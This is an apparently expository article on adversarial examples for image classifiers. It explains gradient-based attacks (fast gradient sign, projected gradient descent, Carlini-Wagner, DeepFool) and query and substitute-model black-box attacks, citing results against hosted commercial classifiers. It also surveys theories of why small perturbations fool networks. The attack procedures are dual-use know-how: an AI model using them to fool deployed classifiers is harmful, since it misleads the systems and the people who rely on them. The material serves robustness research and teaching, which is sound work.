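The gradient describes the loss only very close to the current picture. Many networks set negative sums to zero, so a sum that has no effect on the original picture may begin to matter once the pixels have moved a little. A made-up detector with two pixels is enough to show the problem. Let u and v be the changes to the pixels as fractions of ε, so that both must stay between −1 and 1, and let

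score = −4 + u − 0.2v + max(0, 4u + v − 1),

with "circle" for any score above 0. The original picture has u = v = 0. The last term is zero there and stays zero for very small changes, so the gradient is (1, −0.2). The fast gradient sign method therefore raises u to 1 and lowers v to −1. The score is then −0.8, and the attack has failed. An attacker who takes steps half as long and recalculates the gradient each time succeeds:

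| Step | u | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

After the first step, the last term is above zero and the gradient becomes (5, 0.8). The attack now raises v, which it had lowered at first. The third step would take u to 1.5, outside the budget, so the program sets it back to 1. The final score of 0.8 is the highest possible within the budget.

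This is projected gradient descent. The name comes from optimisation, where programs usually lower a quantity, although here the loss goes up. The program does the following:

1. Start at the original picture, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current picture, and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. Return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit, and any pixel outside the scale from 0 to 1 to the nearest end.
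4. Repeat the second and third steps, often between 7 and 100 times.

*NERO-Net* (2026) explains that under an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient, scaled to a standard length, instead of its signs. If the total change becomes longer than ε, the program shrinks it to length ε.

Even with small steps, the search can stop at a local peak, where every small move lowers the loss even though a higher peak exists elsewhere within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) examined this by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs reached many peaks that were far apart but had similar losses, and the loss usually levelled off after a few steps. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated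 higher peaks might exist.

They also measured the effect of extra steps on a CIFAR10 network they had trained to resist attacks. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. With an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels, its accuracy fell to 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. Testing with the one-step attack alone would therefore have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also notes that the one-step attack underestimates a classifier's worst-case vulnerability.

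Twenty steps may still miss errors, so 45.8% is an upper limit on that network's robust accuracy. *NERO-Net* explains that the exact value is usually too hard to compute, so researchers rely on attacks as tests. AutoAttack, a widely used test, combines four different attacks so that one may find an error the others miss.

### The smallest sufficient change

Both of these methods fix the maximum size of the change and try to raise the loss. Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presents a more effective way to search for that change, called the Carlini-Wagner attack after its inventors.

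The main difficulty is that the picture either has the label t or does not. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference to the label, so the label alone gives the search no direction. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a function g that measures how far t is behind. To calculate g, subtract the score for t from the highest score among the other labels, and use zero if the result is negative. The program then minimises

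‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ),

where the constant c sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the label compared with keeping the change small.

We can work this out by hand for the linear circle detector, whose weights have a Euclidean length of 1. A change of length a in the best direction raises the score from −0.5 to a − 0.5. The program therefore minimises a² + c(0.5 − a) until a reaches 0.5, and a² beyond that. With c = 0.6, the minimum is at a = 0.3, and the picture has not yet crossed the boundary. With any c of 1 or more, the minimum is at a = 0.5, which is the distance to the boundary we found earlier.

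In a network, setting c too high can produce a larger change than necessary, because the first steps lower g as fast as possible, almost regardless of how large the change becomes. The program therefore looks for the smallest c that works by repeatedly halving the range between a value that fails and one that succeeds. In one comparison, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search for c, with 10,000 gradient steps in each.

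"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares seven versions of g. The best version produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst, which was cross-entropy, the loss earlier attacks had used. Cross-entropy is almost flat around a picture the network labels confidently and becomes very steep near the boundary, so no single c suits the whole search. The difference between scores changes much more evenly.

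Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The program writes each one as ½(tanh(z) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every number z, and searches over z, so it doesn't have to cut values off at the limits. At the end it rounds the pixels to whole brightness steps. Rounding can slightly weaken such a small perturbation, so the program can then adjust one pixel at a time to compensate.

In the L∞ version, trying to reduce the largest change directly tends to shrink one pixel's change while another's grows, so Carlini and Wagner use a different formula. They penalise every change above a limit and lower the limit by 10% each time all the changes fit under it.

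They compared the L∞ attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 network had labelled correctly. The table gives the success rates, with the average size of the successful changes in brackets. For the one-step and small-step attacks, they searched for the smallest ε that worked.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Randomly chosen wrong label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
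| Gradient signs, many small steps | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

When any of the 999 wrong labels will do, a one-step attack works as well as one that takes thousands of steps, because the picture only has to leave the region of the correct label. Reaching a particular label is harder, and a larger ε does not help the one-step attack much because it only moves the picture further along the same straight line. The other two attacks can change direction along the way. They take more computing time, though none of the attacks took more than a few minutes per picture.

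Another method, DeepFool, applies the linear distance formula repeatedly. It treats the network as linear around the current picture, calculates the nearest point on the decision boundary, moves there, and repeats until the label changes. On the same network, the changes it made to get any wrong label had an average L2 size of 0.91, compared with 0.32 for Carlini-Wagner. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses a similar linear estimate to choose a starting budget for projected gradient descent. Its program then adjusts the budget for each picture during the attack, so it can search for a small change in one run instead of repeating the attack at many budgets.

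### Attacks without the weights

All of these calculations use the network's weights. An attacker who can only submit pictures and read the resulting probabilities can still estimate the gradient. The simplest way is to change one pixel by a small amount h, submit the picture again and see how the loss changes:

rate of change for pixel i ≈ (loss with pixel i raised by h − original loss) ÷ h

For the circle detector this takes 10,001 queries, one for the original picture and one for each pixel. *ZOO* (2017) raises and lowers each value in turn, which is more accurate but takes two queries per value. Colour pictures have three values per pixel, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calculates that one of 200 by 200 pixels needs 120,001 queries even with the first method. For Inception v3 the number is 268,204. An attack with several steps needs a new gradient at each step.

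However, a rough estimate of the gradient is often enough. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) tested the one-step attack with the correct sign for a randomly selected 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. With ε = 0.05, the attack misled the network on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The linear circle detector shows how this can happen. At ε = 0.01, the changes with random signs nearly cancel out, while the correct 20% raise the score by 0.2. This is a fifth of the effect of using the correct sign everywhere, but about twenty times the effect of random noise. An ε slightly above 0.025 would then be enough to change the label.

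Attackers can save queries by changing all the pixels at once in random directions and combining the results into an approximate gradient. One method of this kind needed an average of 1,735 queries when it succeeded, and it failed on 22.2% of the photographs within a limit of 10,000 queries. Ilyas and colleagues later reduced these figures to 1,117 queries and 4.6%. Their method uses the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients and that the gradient changes little from one step of the attack to the next.

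An attacker can also search for a misleading change without estimating a gradient. Molnar describes an attack by Su, Vargas and Sakurai that changes a single pixel. It starts with several hundred random choices of position and colour and repeatedly combines them into new candidates until one changes the label or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Attacks become much harder if the system returns only a label, as *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) notes. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains why, using a photograph of an aeroplane. If the output is "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", a tiny change to the picture slightly alters the percentages. If the output is only "airplane", the label almost always stays the same, so the estimated gradient is zero. But hiding the percentages does not move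 the decision boundary, so every picture that the classifier mislabelled before is still mislabelled.

An attacker can look for those pictures with a substitute, a separate network trained to imitate the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a substitute on a small set of pictures labelled by the target. They used the substitute's gradient to alter the pictures in directions that affected its output, had the target label the new pictures, and trained the substitute again. Substitutes trained on random noise failed to learn. The researchers then calculated adversarial examples from the trained substitute's weights and submitted them to the target. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of them. In similar tests, classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94%. The researchers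 had set up all three classifiers under their own accounts, and the figures describe the services as they were in 2016.

A substitute does not have to be an exact copy. If a linear substitute for the circle detector has the right sign for 60% of the weights and the wrong sign for 40%, a perturbation calculated from it has a fifth of the full effect on the detector, as in the example with partly random signs. Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients were correlated with the target's. An attacker can also make an adversarial example more likely to fool the target by making the wrong label score much higher than the others on the substitute. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting for this margin, and Carlini and Wagner used it on an ordinary network to make adversarial examples that also fooled a defended one.

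## Why are such small changes available near almost every image?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a decision boundary can run very close to a picture even though almost no random change to the picture crosses it. A short calculation shows how this is possible, but researchers disagree about why training puts boundaries so close to pictures.

### A near boundary that noise rarely crosses

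A CIFAR10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072. Suppose the decision boundary near one photograph is flat. A tester adds random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value, and the classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. How far is the original photograph from the boundary?

Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because movement parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it. Let u be a vector of length 1 pointing straight at the boundary. The noise δ moves the picture by u₁δ₁ + u₂δ₂ + … in that direction. The variance of this sum is 0.1² × (u₁² + u₂² + …) = 0.1², so its standard deviation is 0.1 however many dimensions there are. A normally distributed number is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average 1% of the time, so a boundary that the noise crosses 1%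 of the time is 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 away.

The whole noise vector has 3,072 entries whose squares average 0.01, so its length is typically √30.72, or about 5.5. The nearest error, at a distance of 0.23, is therefore 24 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over all the values, alters each by 0.004, about one of the 255 brightness steps.

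The distance to a flat boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share q of a normal distribution lies. Reducing the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance, to 0.48.

Random testing misses the nearby error because a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary. A random change ten times as long as the shortest misleading one typically moves the photograph only 0.04 towards or away from the boundary, and its chance of crossing is about 1 in 70 million. For a random change twice as long as the shortest misleading one, the chance is below 1 in 10¹⁹⁰.

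*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested this on networks that each distinguished two CIFAR10 classes. The researchers used the gradient to find a misleading change for each picture, then tried 2,000 random changes at one, two, five and ten times its length. Even the longest random changes mostly failed to alter the label, although they made an aeroplane hard for a person to recognise. Training with random noise is an inefficient defence for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on digits with random changes to every pixel, and the fast gradient sign method still fooled it on 86.2% of test digits, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network.

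A boundary can be this close to the data and still separate the classes well. Sutton and colleagues imagine two classes that each fill a ball of radius 1, with centres only 0.1 apart. In three dimensions, a flat boundary halfway between the centres mislabels 46% of the points. In 10,000 dimensions, the same boundary mislabels fewer than two points in a million, even though most points are only about 0.05 away from it. This is because nearly all of a ball's volume in 10,000 dimensions lies close to any flat slice through its centre.

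### Nearly linear networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes can fool networks because networks behave almost linearly. In a linear detector, thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the score. Engineers build networks from nearly linear components because these components are easier to train. One such component sets negative sums to zero and passes positive sums on unchanged.

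If this is right, moving a picture in a straight line along the gradient should produce a wrong label that persists as the picture moves further. Goodfellow and colleagues measured the ten class scores of an MNIST network along such a line. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range. The misleading pictures therefore filled broad regions, which counts against Szegedy and colleagues' guess that they are rare but scattered close to almost every picture, like the rational numbers among the real numbers.

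A radial basis function network is less linear than an ordinary one and gives a high score only near a stored pattern. The same attack made it mislabel 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those wrong labels was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the ordinary network. Such networks don't generalise well, and the researchers could not train deep versions that both resisted the attack and fitted the training data.

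Near-linearity could also help explain transfer. If different classifiers learn similar weights from the same task, a change aligned with one set of weights will be roughly aligned with another. When a neural network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial digit made to fool the network, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the assumption behind this explanation. A network that sets negative sums to zero is exactly linear within each of a huge number of regions. The paper reports that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that a line in the attack direction crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity, but the gradient may change only slightly from one region to the next, and a one-step attack can work as long as the gradient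 stays roughly aligned with the step. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, one step was enough to reach some wrong label but rarely a chosen one, so the linear approximation seems good enough for the easier task but too crude for the harder one.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) objects to the argument even for exactly linear classifiers. Adding pixels increases the effect of an attack, but it also increases the score the attack has to overcome. Suppose the linear circle detector gives an image a score of −0.5 and its constant b is zero. If we split every pixel into four copies with the same weight, changing each pixel by 0.01 adds 4.0 to the score instead of 1.0. But the original score is now −2.0, so the attacker still has to change each pixel by 0.005.

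Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. They needed an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size to make a linear classifier mislabel 99% of the test digits, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Since the enlarged digits contain the same strokes, the test shows that redundant pixels make no difference to the change needed per pixel. It is weaker evidence about pictures whose extra pixels contain independent detail.

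They also constructed a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The pictures have 100 by 100 pixels, like those of the circle detector. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier gives the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. To change the label, an attacker must turn the right half past mid-grey, and a person would also see such a picture as closer to the other class. High dimension and linearity are therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples, because the direction of the weights also matters.

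### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that a boundary can tilt until it lies almost flat against the data without mislabelling more pictures. Suppose a circle detector makes two measurements along perpendicular directions in the space of pictures. The first, u, is 1 for circles and −1 for other shapes. The second, v, measures a faint pattern of pixel differences that is almost absent from real pictures, so v averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.001.

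A detector that uses only u has its boundary at a distance of 1 from every picture. Now tilt the boundary by 89 degrees, so that the score becomes

0.0175u + 0.9998v.

A circle still scores about 0.0175, and v rarely changes this by more than 0.003, so almost every label is still correct. But a change of length 0.0175 now flips the label, so the boundary is 57 times closer than before. This change consists almost entirely of the faint pattern and has almost nothing to do with roundness.

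Tanay and Griffin prove that such a tilt is available for any linear classifier if the data hardly vary in some direction. In one example, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the pictures.

Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting causes the boundary to tilt. They replaced 5% of the pictures in each class of the half-black, half-white task with pure noise, which no rule can label reliably, and trained a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. The boundary tilted by only 3 degrees when the settings allowed some training errors, but by 87 degrees when they required every training picture, including the noise, to get its given label. At 87 degrees, an almost invisible change that looked like static could alter the label, much as with GoogLeNet's panda. On the MNIST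 3s and 7s, the tilt rose from 4 to 83 degrees as they relaxed the limits on the weights. The test error was lowest between these extremes, so the largest tilts came with overfitting rather than better accuracy.

The proof and all these experiments concern linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin hypothesize that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same problem, and they say that nobody yet knows how to limit overfitting in deep networks effectively.

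### Boundaries that follow the images

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel describe how a curved boundary could end up close to every picture. They assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images, just as a sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room.

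A network trained to tell cats from guacamole has to separate pictures of the two that are scattered over this sheet. Shamir and colleagues argue that training does this more easily with a boundary that runs along the sheet than with walls that cut through it between the two groups. Such a boundary bends slightly so that it passes just below each cat and just above each picture of guacamole. The loss is computed only at the training pictures, so it doesn't penalize a boundary that runs through the empty space on either side of the sheet.

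An attacker can then change a cat's label by moving the picture a tiny distance off the sheet. This would explain why the perturbation looks like noise rather than guacamole, since pictures of guacamole lie along the sheet.

In a later version of the paper, Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. The boundary first moves close to the sheet, then develops shallow dimples around the training pictures. They observed this directly in small networks whose data lay on a line in a plane or on a plane in three dimensions. For a CIFAR10 network, they could only measure the average distance from the test pictures to the boundary. That distance fell during the first few passes through the training set and then stopped falling, as the model predicts.

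To test whether misleading changes leave the sheet, researchers approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. They divided the length of each misleading change by the length of its part along the sheet. A high ratio means that the change points mostly off the sheet, but random directions also give a high ratio because most dimensions lie off the sheet. The researchers also measured how much of a change's effect on the scores came from the part along the sheet, and how much larger a misleading change had to be when they confined it to the sheet.

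| Dataset | Ratio expected for a random direction | Ratio for misleading changes | Share of effect along the sheet | Distance of confined attack, compared with ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 8% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2% | 5.7 times |

CIFAR10 is the only dataset where the misleading changes point off the sheet more than random directions do. The last two columns add little independent evidence. If a network is roughly linear near a picture and the ratio is r, an attack confined to the sheet has to go r times as far, and an unconfined attack gets 1/r² of its effect from the part along the sheet. For the three measured ratios, 1/r² is 7%, 3% and 3%, close to the values in the table.

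The measurements show that the networks respond strongly to changes that lead away from natural images, but not that training generally makes them more sensitive in those directions than chance would. The clearest evidence for such extra sensitivity comes from artificial data on curved surfaces, where the ratios were 33 and 18, compared with 4.9 for random directions. When the artificial surface was flat and the classes were linearly separable, the ratio was 1, so the misleading changes stayed on the surface. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST's low ratio has a similar cause, since even a linear classifier does well on MNIST. They leave open why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

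### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

These explanations are all hard to check on photographs, because nobody has a formula for which points in the space are cats. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses the two-sphere task described earlier, where the right answer is always known. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, so each input is a list of 500 numbers, and we can classify it by comparing its distance from the centre with, say, 1.15. In two dimensions, the spheres would be circles. A classifier trained on this task is the nearest thing to a circle detector whose every error we can recognise, although its inputs are points rather than pictures of circles.

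They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. It made no errors. Next they searched for errors with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point after each step so that it stayed on its original sphere and its correct label didn't change. The search found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Two random points on that sphere are usually about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 was 1.25 apart.

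With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search eventually found no errors. With 100, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7, and with 500, at about 0.18.

These results limit the other explanations. The network was trained on fresh random points throughout, and its loss on new points was below one billionth, so overfitting cannot be the only source of close errors. The errors also lay exactly on the sphere, so a misleading change does not have to leave the data's surface. This is weaker evidence about photographs, because a sphere in 500 dimensions has only one direction off its surface at each point, while the sheet of natural images would have thousands.

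### How wrong numbers give right answers

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that squares its weighted sums. With suitably rotated coordinates z₁ to z₅₀₀, its score is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

and it labels a point "inner" if the score is below 1. The network is perfect only if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1.

Suppose half of the coefficients are 0.3 and half are 1.3. All of them are wrong, but their average is 0.8. The squared coordinates of a point on the inner sphere add up to 1, and at a typical point they are spread fairly evenly, so the score is about 0.8 and the point is correctly labelled "inner". A typical point on the outer sphere scores about 0.8 × 1.69 = 1.35 and is also labelled correctly. But an inner point whose length comes mostly from coordinates with a coefficient of 1.3 scores above 1 and is labelled "outer". Such points are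 extremely rare in a random sample, but a gradient search moves straight towards them.

With unlimited training data, this network learned a perfect set of coefficients. With one million training points, most of its 500 coefficients were wrong. The paper gives counts of 325 and 394 wrong coefficients, with estimated error rates of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹. The researchers also started one network with perfect coefficients and continued to train it. After 1,000 steps, adversarial examples had appeared, even though the average loss was still falling. Higher confidence at typical points lowers the loss, and the network gained that confidence by doing worse at rare points.

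### Error rate and distance

The main theorem in *Adversarial Spheres* limits d, the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest mislabelled one. For any classifier on this task that mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, d is at most a constant multiple of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues set the constant to 1 to estimate the largest possible d. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the estimate is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10.

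This is the same formula as for noise near a flat boundary, with σ = 1/√n, roughly the standard deviation of one coordinate of a random point on the sphere. But the theorem does not assume a flat boundary. It relies on an older result in geometry that errors covering a given share of a sphere are furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single round cap.

In three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of a sphere extends about 11 degrees from its pole, so most of the sphere is far from it. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% extends to within 6 degrees of the equator. Nearly all random points lie close to the equator, so they are also close to the cap.

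Gilmer and colleagues compared the formula with 60 networks of three designs, trained on different numbers of points. The measured distances to the nearest error were close to the largest possible ones, even for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. On this task, the distances could therefore increase much only if the networks made fewer errors. Roughly doubling the distance, from 0.10 to 0.21, requires reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

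The theorem does not explain why a network makes any errors. A classifier that compares the distance from the centre with 1.15 makes no errors, and no change shorter than 0.15 can alter its label. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that a method can also find a robust solution from examples. The method links every pair of points whose distance apart is below a threshold slightly more than √2. Points on the inner sphere then form one large cluster, while points on the outer sphere remain isolated, and a small change to a point does not alter this.

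### Natural images are not spheres

The more serious objection is that photographs and digits, unlike points on a sphere, are not spread evenly in all directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that the geometry of spheres likely does not explain adversarial examples in practice by itself. According to the text, the open question is whether real data have enough structure to escape the limit that applies to spheres.

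Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST, whose digits vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others. They placed a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variation so that 1% of the digits lay beyond it. If a classifier made errors only beyond that boundary, the average L2 distance from a digit to the nearest error would be 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average was only 1.3. So the digits' geometry and the error rate do not require errors to be as close as they are in trained networks.

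Results from a network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks support this. The network mislabelled 1.4% of ordinary test digits, twice as many as the ordinary network, but its nearest errors were about 5.0 away on average. Gilmer and colleagues caution that the true distance is probably somewhat smaller, because an attack may not find the nearest error. On the spheres, we would expect a classifier with more errors to have closer ones, but this network's nearest errors were almost four times as far away as the ordinary network's.

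## Are the perturbations meaningless noise or patterns learned from the data?

Many perturbations contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help predict their labels. The main evidence is an experiment in which a network trained on images whose labels looked wrong to people still learned to classify unaltered photographs. But researchers can also construct perturbations that fool one network without containing any pattern useful for predicting the new label, so neither answer covers every adversarial example.

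*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the perturbations are patterns learned from the data. Training rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the label, so a classifier will use some that people cannot see. If a faint pattern predicts "circle", an attacker can reverse it with an equally faint change. The classifier then mislabels the image because it relies on a pattern that really does predict "circle" in the data.

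### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a single number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Let y be +1 for "circle" and −1 for "not a circle". A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over all pictures and their labels. A feature is robust if it still predicts the label after an attacker has changed every picture as harmfully as the budget allows:

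E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0,

where the minimum is over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A useful feature that is not robust helps with ordinary pictures but can mislead the classifier on altered ones.

We can see the difference by modifying the tilted circle detector from the previous section. It combines u, which separates circles from other shapes, with a faint pattern v. Suppose u averages +1 for circles and −1 for other shapes, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Suppose also that v, which averaged zero before, now averages +0.002 for circles and −0.002 for other shapes, with a standard deviation of 0.001 within each class. This could happen if the program that drew the circles smoothed their edges in a particular way.

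After scaling, the usefulness of u is 1 ÷ √2 = 0.71, and that of v is 0.002 ÷ 0.00224 = 0.89, so v, the faint pattern, is the better predictor. If an attacker can change the image by an L2 distance of up to 0.01, the value for u falls only from 0.71 to 0.70, but the value for v becomes (0.002 − 0.01) ÷ 0.00224 = −3.6, which means v predicts the wrong label.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse normally distributed data of this kind mathematically. If the measurements are independent, the most accurate rule weights each one by its average divided by its variance within a class. The weights are 1 for u and 0.002 ÷ 0.000001 = 2,000 for v, so the score is u + 2,000v. This rule labels 98.7% of pictures correctly, compared with 84.1% for u alone. But a change of length 0.01 lowers the average circle's score from 5 to −15, and the rule then mislabels practically every circle. The tilted boundary in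 this example is the most accurate one possible, so more training data would not straighten it. The tilt therefore does not come from overfitting, which Tanay and Griffin gave as the cause of strongly tilted boundaries.

### Training on labels that look wrong

If perturbations are quirks of one network, a new network should learn nothing from them about ordinary photographs. If they contain useful features, it should. To find out, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set from CIFAR10:

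1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the original photographs.
2. Choose a new label for each training photograph. In one version the choice is random. In the other, every class moves to the next one in the list, so every dog becomes a "frog".
3. Use projected gradient descent to alter the photograph until the network gives it the new label. The L2 budget is 0.5, or about two brightness steps per value if the change is spread evenly.
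4. Store the altered photograph with the new label.

A person looking at the second version sees every dog labelled "frog". The researchers trained a new network from scratch on these pictures, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment with ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
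|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The lowest CIFAR10 figure is the most informative. In that training set, a visible dog is a reliable clue to the label "frog". A network that learned this clue would call ordinary dogs frogs and get almost every test photograph wrong. To do better than the 10% expected from guessing, the network had to learn a pattern that the attack had added to the dogs and that also appears in unaltered photographs of frogs.

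On ordinary photographs, the new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted one ("frog" for a dog) 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible animals. When the researchers built the training set in the same way but used a network trained to resist attacks, the new network gave the correct label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted one 65.5% of the time. Whether the procedure teaches correct labels therefore depends on the network used to build the training set.

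### A training set for robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to keep the robust features and discard the rest. They started with a network trained to resist attacks. Its last layer before the scores turns a photograph x into a list of numbers, g(x), which they treated as the network's features. For each x, they picked another training photograph at random and gradually altered it until its list was as close as possible to g(x). They stored the altered photograph with the label of x.

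The altered photograph matches x in the features the resistant network uses. Its other features come from the randomly chosen photograph, so they should be unrelated to the label. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures, with no attacks during training. As a control, they made a second set of pictures using the features of an ordinary network.

| Training | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
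|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on pictures made with the resistant network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures made with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained to resist attacks, on the original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the pictures raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget. The network's design and training procedure were ordinary, so it is hard to blame adversarial examples entirely on them. Stronger attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered robust accuracy by at most two percentage points. At the larger budget, however, the new network has less than a third of the resistant network's robust accuracy. The separation of features is approximate because the researchers could not directly remove those that the resistant network does not use.

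### Replications and objections

*Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, invited other researchers to test these findings and published six comments with replies. The introduction to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical but independently repeated the relabelling experiment and got it to work.

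Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the version with random labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes any link between this feature and the new label. The attack then pushes the feature slightly towards the new label, which creates a weak link that a new network can learn. The network can therefore learn robust features from the perturbations as well as non-robust ones.

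To measure this, Goh fitted a new linear classifier using only ten features from a linear classifier trained to resist attacks. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on the random labels, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the shifted labels. Robust features therefore contributed to the 63.3% accuracy in the random version, but probably not to the 43.7% in the shifted version.

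Another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), showed that the formal definition is too broad, because a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one can count as useful and non-robust. The original tilted detector's score is an example, since it combined the useful u with a v that carried no information about the class.

The relabelling experiment can be used to distinguish such a mixture from a faint pattern that predicts the label. An attack on the original tilted detector changes almost only v. A new detector trained on the shifted labels could learn that v goes with the new label, but v is useless on ordinary pictures. It would also learn to associate u with the wrong label, so it would fail the test. The network in the experiment passed the test, so at least some of the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the label by themselves.

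Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network on CIFAR10 briefly, and it labelled only 63.1% of the test photographs correctly. He then kept only the 18,768 training photographs that the network got wrong, left them unaltered, and gave them the network's wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mislabelled photographs labelled 49.7% of the ordinary test photographs correctly.

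In a stranger version, a network trained to recognise handwritten digits assigned digit labels to photographs of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these photographs and labels classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs.

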